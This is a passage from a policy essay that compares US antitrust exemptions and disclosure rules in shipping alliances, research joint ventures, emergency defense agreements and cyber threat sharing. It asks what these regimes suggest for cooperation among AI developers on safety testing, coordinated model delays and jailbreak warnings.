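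Nothing in the public record suggests that this happened. The Federal Maritime Commission's library page, *Gemini Cooperation Agreement* (2024), lists the 31 May filing as the version that took effect in September. The carriers have amended it three times since. Judging by the published summaries, the amendments cover reserved, military and dual-use cargo, the addition of India, and the timing of talks about seasonal cancellations. None of them mentions charges for space or the committees.

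The FMC itself found the filing short of detail, but it collected the missing facts in confidence, so the published text became no more precise. The exemption also encourages vagueness. Immunity covers the conduct described in the text, so a broad clause protects more than a narrow one and reveals less to customers and rivals. The requirement of "clear and definite" terms should counteract this, but the Gemini filing suggests that quite general terms can pass. Filings can be more precise. The text of an earlier group, THE Alliance, also had a broad clause on cooperation, but it stated that the members initially expected to share 151 ships and gave the range of their sizes. For Gemini, DOJ took the figure of about 290 ships from a Maersk press release.

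Publication did constrain the carriers somewhat. Their immunity covers only what they have filed, so they normally have to go through the same public procedure to change what they may do together. In January 2026 they filed an amendment that changed only when they would discuss possible seasonal "blankings" (cancelled sailings), and it took effect 45 days later. Blanking reduces the space customers can buy. The Loadstar reported that the two carriers had cancelled 16 sailings around Chinese New Year in February 2026. An exporter affected by a cancellation could read the clause and learn that the carriers may plan cancellations together, but not what they said in those discussions.

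The exporter's next step is less clear. DOJ compared Gemini with an alliance in which American Airlines and JetBlue jointly decided which of them would fly which routes in the north-eastern United States. That alliance had no exemption, and when DOJ sued, a court held that it violated the Sherman Act. Gemini's customers have the full text of their carriers' agreement, but they cannot bring a similar case while the carriers comply with it. They can write to the FMC and hope that it sues. Because this remedy is weak, publication mainly informs the public and Congress about the exemption and does little to protect individual customers.

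Filing rules also don't reveal agreements that companies hide, so the carriers that file are not necessarily the ones to worry about. In its comment, DOJ cites a conspiracy among shipping companies to fix prices and divide markets for transporting cars and trucks, which led to charges against 13 executives and 5 companies and to more than $255 million in criminal fines.

It is hard to judge from outside whether Gemini has harmed customers. Hapag-Lloyd's *Gemini network 2026* (2026) claims that at least 90 percent of the network's sailings keep to schedule, which would be a real benefit if accurate. But this is the company's own figure, and it measures punctuality, not price. The monitoring data that could show whether competition has suffered are confidential. One filing also cannot show what carriers leave out of their agreements because they know that everyone will read them. On the visible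 evidence, publication brought informed criticism but did little, if anything, to change the terms.

### Export certificates put the government's description on record

The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 takes a different approach. Competitors who want to sell abroad together can apply to the Commerce Department for a certificate of review. Commerce may issue one only if the Attorney General agrees that the conduct meets the statute's competition standards, including that it will not substantially lessen competition within the United States. Commerce publishes a notice that names the applicants and describes the proposed conduct, and later publishes a summary of any certificate it issues. It does not disclose the applicants' confidential business information.

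So under the export procedure, people read an official description of the permitted conduct instead of the contract. In some respects, though, the public is better protected than the customers of a shipping alliance. The government must decide that the conduct is acceptable before immunity begins, and anyone aggrieved by the decision has 30 days to challenge it in court. The certificate protects its holders from criminal prosecution and triple damages, but anyone injured by conduct that falls short of the statute's standards can still sue for actual damages or an injunction.

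### Which AI terms companies could publish in full

An AI law modelled on the Shipping Act would make an agreement's existence, parties and restrictions public and keep the developers' reasons confidential. That is close to the division that customers' interests and the risk from attackers call for. The terms of a standing agreement to delay dangerous models could be published without helping anyone build a weapon. They could state which companies belong, which models are covered, who decides that a delay is necessary, how long a delay may last, and what members may do with information they receive. They could also forbid members to exchange prices.

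The rules for joining and leaving could be public too. The Shipping Act requires a "conference", a group of carriers that sets common rates, to admit on reasonable and equal terms any carrier willing to serve the route, and to let members leave without penalty. The conference must also hire an independent body to police its members if one of them asks. Equal admission would be harder in AI because of the risk of leaks, but the agreement could require every developer, large or small, to pass an outside security audit before joining.

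The shipping rules require parties to file their complete understanding, which would cause trouble if applied unchanged to AI safety agreements. If developers agreed that a certain score on a certain biology test triggers a delay, they would have to publish both the test and the score, or leave them out and risk their immunity. The shipping rules already allow some exceptions. Carriers may adopt voluntary guidelines for their contracts with customers and submit them to the FMC in confidence, and agreements may omit details that the regulations specifically exempt from filing. An AI statute could similarly list the details that belong in a confidential annex, such as test questions, trigger scores and the methods members use to transmit files. A closed list would leave less room for abuse than a general right to withhold sensitive terms.

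It would also need to demand more precision than the FMC obtained from Gemini. An AI agreement providing that "the parties may discuss and agree on the timing of model releases" would reveal nothing dangerous, but it would give immunity to almost any slowdown, including one that served only to protect the members' profits. A better clause would provide that if a model fails an agreed test for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risk, no member will release a comparable model for up to 90 days. Competitors could check whether the members' releases matched that clause, and attackers would learn only that the companies run these tests, which is already widely known.

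Under the FMC's rules, port terminals and carriers do not have to file their routine service agreements, but unfiled agreements get no antitrust immunity under the Act. A similar rule would let AI developers warn each other about a jailbreak without filing each warning, and they would have to file only when they wanted immunity. This would answer part of the Forum's objection to mandatory notices.

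The shipping model fits worst when members use their powers. Cargo owners find out about a cancelled sailing because the ship does not come, and the published agreement helps them understand why. People outside an AI company may not know that a delayed model exists. If the power to delay were published but every use of it were kept confidential, as minutes are under the Shipping Act, AI customers would know less than cargo owners do. Publishing the dates when the power was used, some months late, would narrow the gap, especially if the agency added how long each delay had lasted.

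## Research joint ventures: a public notice in general terms

Competitors who do research together in the United States can obtain some antitrust protection while disclosing far less than shipping lines must. Under the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, they notify the government of their venture, and the government publishes a notice that names them and describes their plans in general terms. The protection is also weaker, because the Act limits what a successful plaintiff can collect, whereas the Shipping Act removes the antitrust claim.

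Congress passed the first version in 1984 for research and development, and extended it to joint production in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004. In its findings for the 1993 changes, reproduced in the U.S. Code, Congress said that businesses might have "mistakenly perceived" the antitrust laws as an obstacle to useful cooperation, and that clarifying the law would help. AI companies now make a similar complaint about antitrust law.

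### What filers receive

The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason rather than condemn it *per se*. According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, a guide for companies, this protection is automatic. Only the Act's limit on damages depends on notification.

A plaintiff who wins against a notified venture recovers its actual loss, interest and the cost of the suit, including a reasonable attorney's fee, but not triple damages. The same limit applies to state attorneys general and to claims under similar state laws. The limit can decide whether anyone sues. Suppose a customer has lost $2 million to an illegal agreement and has a one-in-four chance of proving it. Its lawyers would cost $800,000, which the defendants would repay only if the customer won. With triple damages, the suit is worth $900,000 on average (a quarter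 of $6 million, less three quarters of $800,000). With actual damages, the customer would lose $100,000 on average, and would need $400,000 in interest on a winning award to break even. A venture's members would make similar calculations.

Plaintiffs can still ask a court to stop the conduct, and DOJ and the FTC can still sue. But under the Act, a plaintiff must pay a joint venture's legal costs if a court finds the claim against it frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation.

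### From written agreement to published notice

Within 90 days of signing a written agreement to form the venture, any party may notify DOJ and the FTC on the venture's behalf. A research venture has to disclose only the identities of its parties and its "nature and objectives". Under DOJ's guide, the venture sends a letter containing these facts and may add whatever else it wishes. The parties do not have to send the agreement.

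DOJ or the FTC then has 30 days to publish a notice in the Federal Register that identifies the parties and describes the planned activity "in general terms". The Act entitles the parties to see the notice before it is published. In practice, they also write the draft, for which DOJ provides a template, *Joint Venture Notice*. DOJ publishes the notice only after someone the parties have chosen approves the text. The parties can withdraw the notification before publication, but then they lose the limit on damages.

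Neither agency has to approve the venture, and the Act provides no comment period. The parties can start work before they file. The limit on damages takes effect when the notice appears or, if the notice is late, 30 days after the agency received the filing. It then applies to any later lawsuit over conduct within the scope of the notification, apparently even conduct before the filing.

Everything else the parties submit is exempt from FOIA, as is anything DOJ or the FTC learns while investigating the venture for a possible antitrust violation. If DOJ investigated a notified AI venture and took no action, a competitor could not use FOIA to find out why. The material can be disclosed in a court or administrative proceeding, under a protective order.

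A venture must report changes in its membership within 90 days to keep its protection, and DOJ's guide requires the same for changes in its nature or objectives. The 1993 amendments also called for reports listing the newly notified ventures, their purposes and their parties, according to the U.S. Code (2011). The reports had to list any antitrust cases that DOJ or the FTC had brought over notified ventures, so that readers could see how often the agencies had challenged one.

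### The MLCommons notices

MLCommons is a consortium that develops benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. It grew out of MLPerf, a project that researchers from industry and universities proposed in early 2018 to measure the performance of machine learning systems (Google, *From MLPerf to MLCommons*, 2020).

MLCommons notified the Department of Justice and the FTC on 15 September 2020, and the department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register two weeks later. It lists 46 parties, including the rival chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, as well as Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu. MLCommons announced its launch on 3 December, about nine weeks after the notice appeared, so anyone who read the Federal Register closely could have learned who its members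 were before the announcement.

The notice describes the planned activity in one long sentence. MLCommons would advance machine learning and its benefits to society, do joint research on its "measurement and validation", publish the results, and undertake "those other activities which the Board of Directors may from time to time approve".

On 29 January 2026 MLCommons filed an update. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026), 18 parties had joined and two had left, but "No other changes have been made in either the membership or planned activity". From this notice a reader can learn:

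- the names and locations of the new parties (five companies and 13 individuals) and of the two companies that left
- that membership remains open
- that MLCommons filed in order to limit the damages plaintiffs could recover
- when it first filed, when it last filed before this, and where to find both notices

A reader cannot learn from it:

- who the other members are
- what MLCommons is testing, how, or on whose models
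- what the members have promised each other, or what they may do with each other's results
- why two companies left
- whether DOJ or the FTC has any concerns about the venture

DOJ lets ventures report only changes in membership, so anyone checking whether OpenAI belongs to MLCommons would have to read every notice since 2020.

These descriptions also leave out the consortium's work on safety. In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark that rates how chatbots respond to prompts about hazards such as weapons and violent crime. The Department of Justice notice of a filing on 26 February 2025 again recorded no change in planned activity. That was probably legally correct, because testing chatbots is a kind of "measurement and validation". The public still learned of the benchmark because MLCommons publicised it, but a more secretive group could start grading its competitors'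 products for safety without any sign of this appearing in the Federal Register.

DOJ often publishes late. It took 14 days to publish MLCommons' September 2020 filing, 43 days for November 2023, 20 for February 2025, 64 for October 2025 and 56 for January 2026. It took 180 days to publish an earlier update from a research group called the BIOMAP-Consortium, according to the group's next notice, which was printed just before the latest MLCommons one. These delays don't hurt the filers, because their protection starts after 30 days anyway. But when DOJ publishes late, customers and rivals learn of the change only after it has begun to limit what they can recover.

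### Little that is dangerous, and little to test

The Act avoids most information hazards because companies never have to file the dangerous material. They don't have to describe a safety finding or their security practices, so the agencies have nothing to redact and a hacker who broke into DOJ's files would gain little. MLCommons keeps some of AILuminate's prompts private, partly so that developers cannot train their models to pass the test, and it could notify the agencies of the venture without submitting those prompts. A venture that tested whether models could help design a pathogen could describe its purpose as "research on the evaluation of AI models". An unusual member's name might still hint at the subject of the research, but this is unlikely in a consortium as large as MLCommons.

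The general description is nearly useless to an outsider who wants to check a venture for harm to competition. DOJ could write 13 pages about Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd's agreement because it could point to particular clauses. A critic of MLCommons could use its 2020 notice only to test whether the consortium measures machine learning, and even a clear departure from that might count as one of the "other activities" that its board may approve.

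The limit on damages covers conduct within the scope of the confidential notification, not just the conduct described in the published notice. A venture may have told DOJ much more than it told the public, so an injured customer may have to decide whether to sue without knowing whether it could recover $2 million or $6 million. If the case turns out to have no foundation, the customer pays both sides' lawyers. In practice the notification and the notice may be almost identical, since DOJ asks for little detail in either.

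The best defence of the short notice is that the Act takes little away from the people a venture might hurt. They can still sue, and can then ask the court to make the members produce the agreement. Publishing the terms matters much more where filing removes the right to sue, as it does in shipping. If a law gave AI companies full immunity in return for a notice like the one for MLCommons, their customers would have no remedy and would lack the information to argue for one.

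Congress could improve the notice without revealing dangerous information by requiring the parties to state whether, how and for how long their agreement restricts what they may do outside the venture. Most research ventures would report no restrictions, so readers could concentrate on the others.

### Does fast, informal collaboration fit?

Schnabel and Crane argue in Just Security that AI companies can rarely use this procedure. An engineer who finds a way around one model's safeguards may realise that it also works on competitors' models, and may need to warn them before an attacker finds it. That requires a quick conversation between engineers, and "[f]ormalized contractual arrangements will often not be helpful or appropriate". But the Act's notification procedure depends on a written agreement. Because the law is unclear, company lawyers are also reluctant to let engineers contact their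 counterparts without one.

The Act's 90-day notification period starts when the parties sign a written agreement, so engineers who have signed nothing have nothing to report. But the Act does not prescribe the agreement's form or length. Two developers could sign a one-page agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, send the first warning that afternoon, and file within 90 days. Later warnings of the same kind would need no new agreement or filing.

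Existing collaborations suggest that companies can put agreements in writing when they want to. MLPerf worked without a formal consortium for more than two years before MLCommons filed. The Frontier Model Forum's members have had a written agreement since March 2025, and the categories in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* would cover most urgent warnings about a jailbreak. If the arrangement qualified, any member that wanted to limit the group's exposure to damages could have filed a notification by late June 2025. But the six large companies took about a year to negotiate that agreement, so reaching a contract can be slow even if filing it is quick. A start-up outside the Forum, with no agreement and perhaps no antitrust lawyer, is much closer to the situation that Schnabel and Crane describe.

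Even an unwritten collaboration may get the benefit of the rule of reason, because the Act defines a joint venture broadly, as "any group of activities" by two or more persons for purposes that include exchanging and analysing research information. Some doubt remains, because the guarantee applies to "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture", and a court might not find a contract in a few messages between engineers. The engineers' companies would clearly lack the limit on damages. That matters little for a warning about a jailbreak, since it is hard to see which customer would lose money because two companies had repaired their models, and even tripled damages would be almost nothing. The companies may worry more about the cost of defending a weak suit, which the Act lets them recover only if the suit was baseless.

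Larger joint projects are a better test, because companies have time to plan them. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models in their 2025 exercise, and repeats a suggestion that antitrust concerns may discourage joint work on unreleased ones. Both companies have large legal departments and could have signed a testing agreement and filed notice of it. If antitrust concerns did narrow the exercise, the paperwork is a poor explanation. The companies may have been more worried about showing a rival what they were about to release.

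### Agreements that notification cannot protect

The more serious obstacle is the Act's list of activities that do not count as part of a joint venture. The list includes agreements that restrict a party's production outside the venture, restrict the products or services it provides, or divide a market between competitors. It also includes agreements that restrict a party's other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to prevent misuse of the venture's results or of confidential information that a party contributed.

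A coordinated delay restricts what each developer may release and may restrict its research as well. A joint decision to cut off a customer suspected of distillation restricts the provision of a service. The companies could not rely on the exception for protecting confidential information, which does not cover restrictions on providing services. Neither agreement would qualify for the Act's guaranteed rule of reason or its limit on damages, even if the companies wrote it carefully and filed promptly.

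The law firm Holland & Knight similarly concluded after Amodei's September 2026 essay that the Act offers "only partial protection" for agreements to slow AI development. The firm contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The Act suits the second promise well, but it does not cover limits on the computing power used in training, one of the forms of coordination the firm discusses.

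The provisions on standards would probably not help the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed. To qualify, a standards organisation must have procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, which a closed body of three developers would struggle to do. Even if it qualified, the protection would belong to the organisation, and the companies whose staff wrote the standards would remain liable for triple damages if they took part in a violation and stood to benefit directly from the standard.

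Felstead suggests that Congress could model new protections for AI safety work on existing frameworks for joint research and information sharing. For joint testing, the Act needs little change beyond a more informative notice. Extending it to coordinated delays would mean lifting its exclusions for restrictions on production and research. Those exclusions now limit the harm that a vague notice can hide, so Congress would then have to require the parties to publish the actual restrictions, as shipping lines must.

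## Emergency and biodefense agreements: government chairs the meetings

Under two emergency laws, federal officials attend the meetings where competitors make their plans, whereas shipping lines and research ventures plan in private and send the government a document. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 covers agreements that help the country respond to a threat, such as a pandemic or a shortage of nuclear fuel. Section 405 of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 covers companies that develop vaccines, drugs and other products against dangerous diseases. Officials can hear information that would be too sensitive to publish, but outsiders have to rely on those officials to notice abuse.

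### How a section 708 agreement takes effect

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to secure military supplies. Its definition of "national defense" now includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office.

Under the U.S. Code, the president must initiate the agreement after finding conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence, so companies cannot get protection by drafting and filing their own. The president may delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, called the sponsor. Before talking to industry, the sponsor must normally consult DOJ and the FTC and get the Attorney General's approval.

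The sponsor or a delegate chairs the meetings that develop the agreement, and representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC chairman take part. A notice must appear in the Federal Register at least seven days before each meeting. Anyone interested may send written comments, and may attend unless the sponsor finds a legal ground for closing the meeting. DOJ and the FTC receive a verbatim transcript.

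Before a section 708 agreement can take effect, the sponsor must certify that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must also find that its purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" with a less anticompetitive agreement or with none, and must publish that finding. A shipping agreement, by contrast, takes effect if the Federal Maritime Commission does nothing. A section 708 agreement expires after five years unless both officials renew their findings and publish them. The Antitrust Modernization Commission wanted a stronger check, with renewal left to Congress.

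The participants carry out the agreement through "plans of action", which need the same approvals. Attendance rules are looser at this stage: a federal employee must be present, but the sponsor, DOJ and the FTC need only be notified and allowed to attend. The public may attend unless the sponsor closes the meeting on a ground listed in the federal open-meetings law. The sponsor must publish notice before an open meeting, or no later than ten days after a closed one.

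Participants must keep records and let the sponsor, DOJ and the FTC copy them. The public can inspect whatever those officials obtain, except material covered by FOIA's exemptions for classified information, information that another statute makes secret, and confidential commercial information. Until Congress allowed more secrecy in 1991, the commercial exemption did not apply to these records, and a sponsor could close a meeting only on the other two grounds.

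An outsider who thinks the sponsor has wrongly closed a meeting or withheld a transcript can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge decides the question anew and may read the transcript in private. The government has to justify the secrecy.

Participants have a defence if someone sues or prosecutes them under antitrust law. They must prove that they acted within the scope of an approved agreement or plan and followed the rules, and the government must have authorised and actively supervised the arrangement. The defence fails if the other side shows that the participants acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. In an emergency, participants also have a defence against claims for breach of contract. For example, if a hospital orders 100,000 masks and the manufacturer sends them to a harder-hit city under a plan of action, the hospital may be unable to recover under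 antitrust or contract law, although the manufacturer must still do what it can to limit the damage.

### FEMA's COVID-19 agreement

In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 to organise the supply of medical goods. It announced a public meeting on 12 May, held it on 21 May and took comments until 5 June, receiving 34. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register on 17 August with the full text of the agreement. The Attorney General's finding appeared the same day in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020).

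The agreement gives FEMA more control than the statute requires. A FEMA executive must initiate or approve every meeting in advance, set the agenda and keep a record, and FEMA has final authority over what participants do. The agreement generally has companies send sensitive data to FEMA instead of to each other, and has FEMA combine the data and remove names before sharing them. Anyone who receives a competitor's information can use it only for the purposes of the plan, and is asked to sequester it on leaving. DOJ and FTC representatives can review any proposed action, and must warn the committee if they think it goes beyond the antitrust protection.

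The August text left specific obligations to the plans of action, which FEMA also published in full. The first plan, for protective equipment such as masks and gowns, appeared in December 2020. Four more followed in May 2021, covering test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases, and all four are in a Federal Register (2021) notice.

The test-kit plan is fairly informative. It sets up six sub-committees, for subjects such as laboratory tests and swabs. Only FEMA may allocate scarce kits among competing buyers, and only when it has determined that there is an acute shortage. The sensitive information that participants may share includes prices, customer lists, inventories and production capacity. A hospital could learn from the plan that its suppliers might be discussing its orders with FEMA, and perhaps with one another, but not what they had said.

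The meetings were less open than the texts. The table gives the first ones.

| Meeting | Access | Notice in the Federal Register |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2020, to develop the agreement | Public | 12 May |
| 13 October 2020, first meeting to carry it out | Partly open | 8 October |
| 14, 16 and 18 December 2020, on protective equipment | Closed | 23 December |
| 21 December 2020 | Apparently closed, since the notice came afterwards | 31 December |

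FEMA (2020) announced the October meeting five days ahead, and the notice containing the first plan, also FEMA (2020), confirms that part of the meeting was open. FEMA (2020) published notice of the 21 December meeting on the tenth day after it, the last day the statute allows for a closed meeting.

The Federal Register (2020) notice of the three December meetings gives their dates, times and objectives. The sub-committee was to set priorities for protective equipment, choose its first tasks, identify gaps in information and suggest more participants. Delegates of the Attorney General and the FTC chairman attended. FEMA excluded the public because the discussions could have required participants to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and because openness could have had "a strong chilling effect" on companies, which might then have withdrawn and undermined the agreement.

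The first reason is a good one for closing part of a meeting, since a glove manufacturer should not have to describe its spare capacity in front of rivals and customers. But a discussion of which tasks to do first, or whom else to invite, need not involve trade secrets, and FEMA had opened part of the October meeting. FEMA also published its notice after the December meetings, when it knew what the participants had said, but still claimed only that the meetings "could have" required such disclosures, so readers cannot tell whether any trade secret came up.

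The second reason would justify closing almost any meeting, because companies nearly always prefer to talk in private. Sponsors could not use either of these grounds before 1991.

FEMA published less about who took part. The agreement promised a public notice whenever a participant joined or left, and an annual list of participants. But FEMA's January 2021 fact sheet, *Voluntary Agreement with Private Industry to Respond to Pandemics*, described the participants only as "a wide range" of distributors, manufacturers, industry associations and others. The fact sheet promised quarterly public meetings. Membership mattered to companies. At the May 2020 meeting, the medical device association AdvaMed asked to be included, and FEMA replied that it would invite relevant organisations, according to MedTech Dive.

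In October 2021, a notice by FEMA (2021) covered meetings at which a sub-committee would set priorities for oxygen, again with DOJ and FTC delegates present. The public record makes it hard to judge what the agreement achieved. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) counted 73 priority contracts and orders and 60 projects to expand production, compared with one voluntary agreement. Its example of what that agreement had produced was a plan for coordinating the distribution of protective equipment. FEMA's *Defense Production Act Voluntary Agreement Report to Congress* (2021) covers 2020 but is dated 10 August 2021, about eight months after the closed December meetings it describes.

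The agreement was due to expire in August 2025. FEMA could have renewed it, but renewal requires published findings, and none seem to have appeared.

### The nuclear fuel consortium and the Act's current status

GAO reported in June 2025 that FEMA was the only agency to have set up a new voluntary agreement since 2018. Later that year the Department of Energy used section 708 for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies. The United States depends heavily on foreign enriched uranium, according to the department's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain*. The consortium is meant to secure domestic capacity for every stage from mining to reprocessing.

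The U.S. Department of Energy published a draft agreement on 17 November 2025 and took comments for one week (*DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment*, 2025). FEMA had taken comments for more than three weeks during a pandemic. On 12 December the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division made the required finding, and a notice appeared a week later.

That notice, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025), describes the consortium's purpose and then repeats the statutory test. It does not identify the less restrictive alternatives DOJ considered or explain why they would fail. It also quotes the finding as covering a "plan of action", although the notice concerns the voluntary agreement. This may be a drafting slip, but it suggests that the published finding is largely boilerplate. A small fuel company that feared exclusion would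 have no specific reasoning to challenge.

The consortium may since have moved to an updated agreement. *U.S. Justice Department approves updated DOE nuclear fuel consortium plan*, an undated article on the financial website Traders Union, reports that DOJ approved the agreement and its plans of action.

Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains that Congress has made section 708's antitrust protection for voluntary agreements permanent. DOJ's finding in December 2025 confirms that the government still treats it as in force.

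### Medical countermeasures: section 405

Mask shortages were public knowledge in 2020, so the secrets in FEMA's meetings were mostly commercial. Companies that prepare for a biological attack may have to discuss more dangerous information. Suppose three manufacturers are working on smallpox treatments, and one finds a mutation that makes the virus resistant to all of the treatments. The others need to know this to design a better drug, but publishing it would create what Bostrom calls a data hazard.

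Section 405 lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services hold meetings with companies that develop such products, which the law calls countermeasures. The health secretary must first tell the Attorney General, the FTC chairman and the Secretary of Homeland Security about each meeting and its topics, and all three may attend. The health secretary chairs the meeting and decides which companies and others involved with the product may come. Discussion must stay within the activities the law covers, such as developing, manufacturing and storing a countermeasure. The health secretary may not force anyone to reveal confidential commercial information, and must run the meeting in a way that protects both that information and national security information from disclosure.

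The Secretary must keep a complete verbatim transcript. It is exempt from FOIA only to the extent that the Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, determines that releasing it would threaten national security. This rule suits dangerous information better than section 708 does, because the Secretary has to consider the harm disclosure could do and can withhold one passage while releasing the rest. FOIA's Exemption 4 would still protect companies' commercial secrets.

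Taking part in a properly run meeting does not violate the antitrust laws, but this protection does not cover agreements reached there. The Secretary must send a written agreement to the Attorney General and the FTC chairman, explaining its purpose, its methods and why these particular companies need to cooperate. The Attorney General then has 15 business days, and may take 10 more, to decide whether the agreement would have a substantial anticompetitive effect that is not reasonably necessary to make the countermeasure available. The Attorney General can approve part of an agreement or propose changes, and reviews each exemption after three years. A company that uses information from the agreement for any other purpose loses the protection for that use.

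Section 405 therefore protects discussion and joint action separately. The first protection would let three manufacturers share information about the resistant virus. They would need the second to divide the research so that each worked on a different drug.

Outsiders learn much less under section 405 than under section 708. The public has no right to attend the meetings, and the law does not require the government to publish meeting notices, the agreements or the Attorney General's reasons. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman must report to Congress on how the exemption is used.

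No company appears to have publicly used an exemption under section 405, even during COVID-19, though some may have used one without publicity, since the law does not require publication. In July 2020, six companies developing antibody treatments, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, wanted to share information about their manufacturing capacity and asked DOJ whether it would challenge the plan. DOJ replied in a published business review letter that it did not currently intend to. The letter gave the companies no immunity from private suits, so they may have thought the risk of a suit was small or the section 405 procedure too slow. Congress has authorized the exemption only for limited periods. A 2019 law extended it to December 2023, and a company relying on it now would have to confirm that a later extension applies.

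### Can an official in the room replace outside scrutiny?

An official who attends a meeting can learn things that no published text contains. DOJ could read the Gemini Cooperation's clause on committees, but it could not hear what the committees discussed. If two distributors had started to divide up their customers at one of FEMA's meetings, a DOJ lawyer in the room could have stopped them at once. When information would help an attacker, having an official attend is better than publishing it, provided the official is competent and independent.

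The sponsor's independence is doubtful. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary, invites the participants, chairs the meetings and decides whether to close them. It also reports to Congress every year on what the agreement has contributed. An agency that has built its emergency plan around an agreement will not want to report that the agreement was a mistake. The sponsor needs the companies more than they need the agreement, because they can leave. FEMA acknowledged this when it closed the December meetings for fear that participants would withdraw. The same fear could make a chair reluctant to rebuke a large manufacturer or to insist that a smaller rival be admitted.

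DOJ and the FTC are a better check because they do not need the agreement to succeed. The statute lets the Attorney General end or modify an agreement at any time, and both agencies must monitor it. But they are not required to attend the meetings held under it, and their officials answer to the president who wants the agreement. The executive order behind the nuclear fuel consortium directed the Energy Secretary to seek agreements "in coordination with" the Attorney General and the FTC chairman. The Attorney General's department then had to find that no less restrictive arrangement would do. That finding may have been right, but it would have been awkward for the department to find otherwise.

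Officials from the antitrust agencies may also lack the knowledge to assess the technical claims they hear. A lawyer can recognise a conversation about prices but probably cannot judge whether an AI model is too dangerous to release, so an AI version of section 708 would need an independent technical evaluator at the meetings too.

Even good officials hear mainly from the people they invite. A clinic whose supplier has stopped delivering, or a small manufacturer that was not invited, knows about effects of the agreement that participants may not mention. Section 708 requires participants to be reasonably representative of their industry, but customers are not part of the industry. Attendance by officials cannot replace this information, which reaches the government only if the people affected know the agreement exists.

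Section 708 gives them some help without publishing what the companies said. The sponsor must announce even a closed meeting, with its date, subject and the reason for closing it, so the clinic knows which transcript to request. If the sponsor refuses, a judge, who is outside the executive branch, can read the transcript and decide whether the secrecy is justified without exposing dangerous passages. Lawsuits are expensive, however, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The procedure would work better if an independent reviewer read a sample of closed transcripts without waiting for a complaint.

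Meeting notices can reveal an emergency, just as filings can. Three closed meetings in one week revealed little in December 2020 because everyone already knew about the pandemic, but a sudden run of meetings between AI developers would reveal more. Meeting on a fixed schedule would hide most of this signal.

FEMA's rule that an official must approve each meeting in advance would also be too slow for urgent warnings about jailbreaks. It suits rare decisions that greatly affect customers, such as postponing a model or cutting off a group of users. A day's wait for a federal chair would matter little compared with months of delay for those customers.

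## Cyber threat sharing and foreign investment review: reports to Congress

Companies exchange warnings about cyber attacks too often and too quickly for a federal official to chair every conversation, as FEMA did with medical suppliers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts these exchanges from antitrust law without requiring anyone to file anything. Instead, inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, report to Congress on how the system works. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, makes security agreements with companies and keeps the terms secret. It also reports to Congress, which is the main outside check on both arrangements.

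### Public letters and a policy statement

Before 2015, companies that wanted reassurance could ask DOJ for a business review letter. Six antibody developers obtained one in 2020. DOJ publishes the request and its answer, and normally the supporting documents. A company can ask DOJ to withhold information whose release would hurt the company's operations or business relationships. Like FOIA's Exemption 4, this ground is commercial and does not cover danger to the public.

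In October 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, obtained a letter for a plan to exchange cybersecurity information. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission built on that letter in a joint policy statement in April 2014, telling companies that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Information about cyber threats is usually technical, such as the pattern of code that identifies a malicious program, and a competitor can learn little from it about prices, output or business plans.

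The statement did not exempt anyone. According to the National Law Review, the agencies said they would judge exchanges under the rule of reason, considering how much the sharing improves network security and efficiency, what kind of information companies share, and whether the exchange is likely to harm competition. To assess harm, the Department of Justice considers whether an agreement makes companies more able or more inclined to raise prices, or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. The agencies also warned companies not to use the exchanges as cover for fixing prices, according to another National Law Review article.

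The first company to test the statement was CyberPoint International, which planned a platform called TruSTAR (True Security Through Anonymous Reporting) where members would share data about threats and attacks and work out remedies together. On 3 October 2014 the Department of Justice (2014) announced that it would not challenge the plan. Venable's *DOJ Letter on Cybersecurity Offers Guidance for Association-Sponsored Information Exchanges* (2014) treated the department's letter as a reminder to trade associations to check their own exchanges for antitrust risk, so the letter also informed people who had no interest in joining the platform.

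The Department of Justice's *Response To CyberPoint International (BR) Request For Business Review Letter* is still easy to find on its own page on the department's website, which DOJ updated in September 2026. The public could learn from the letter that the platform was planned, who would run it and what sort of information it would carry, none of which would help an attacker. But DOJ was judging a proposal, so the letter could not show who later joined or what they exchanged. Anonymous reporting makes a company more willing to admit that its network has been breached, but it also makes the membership harder to trace.

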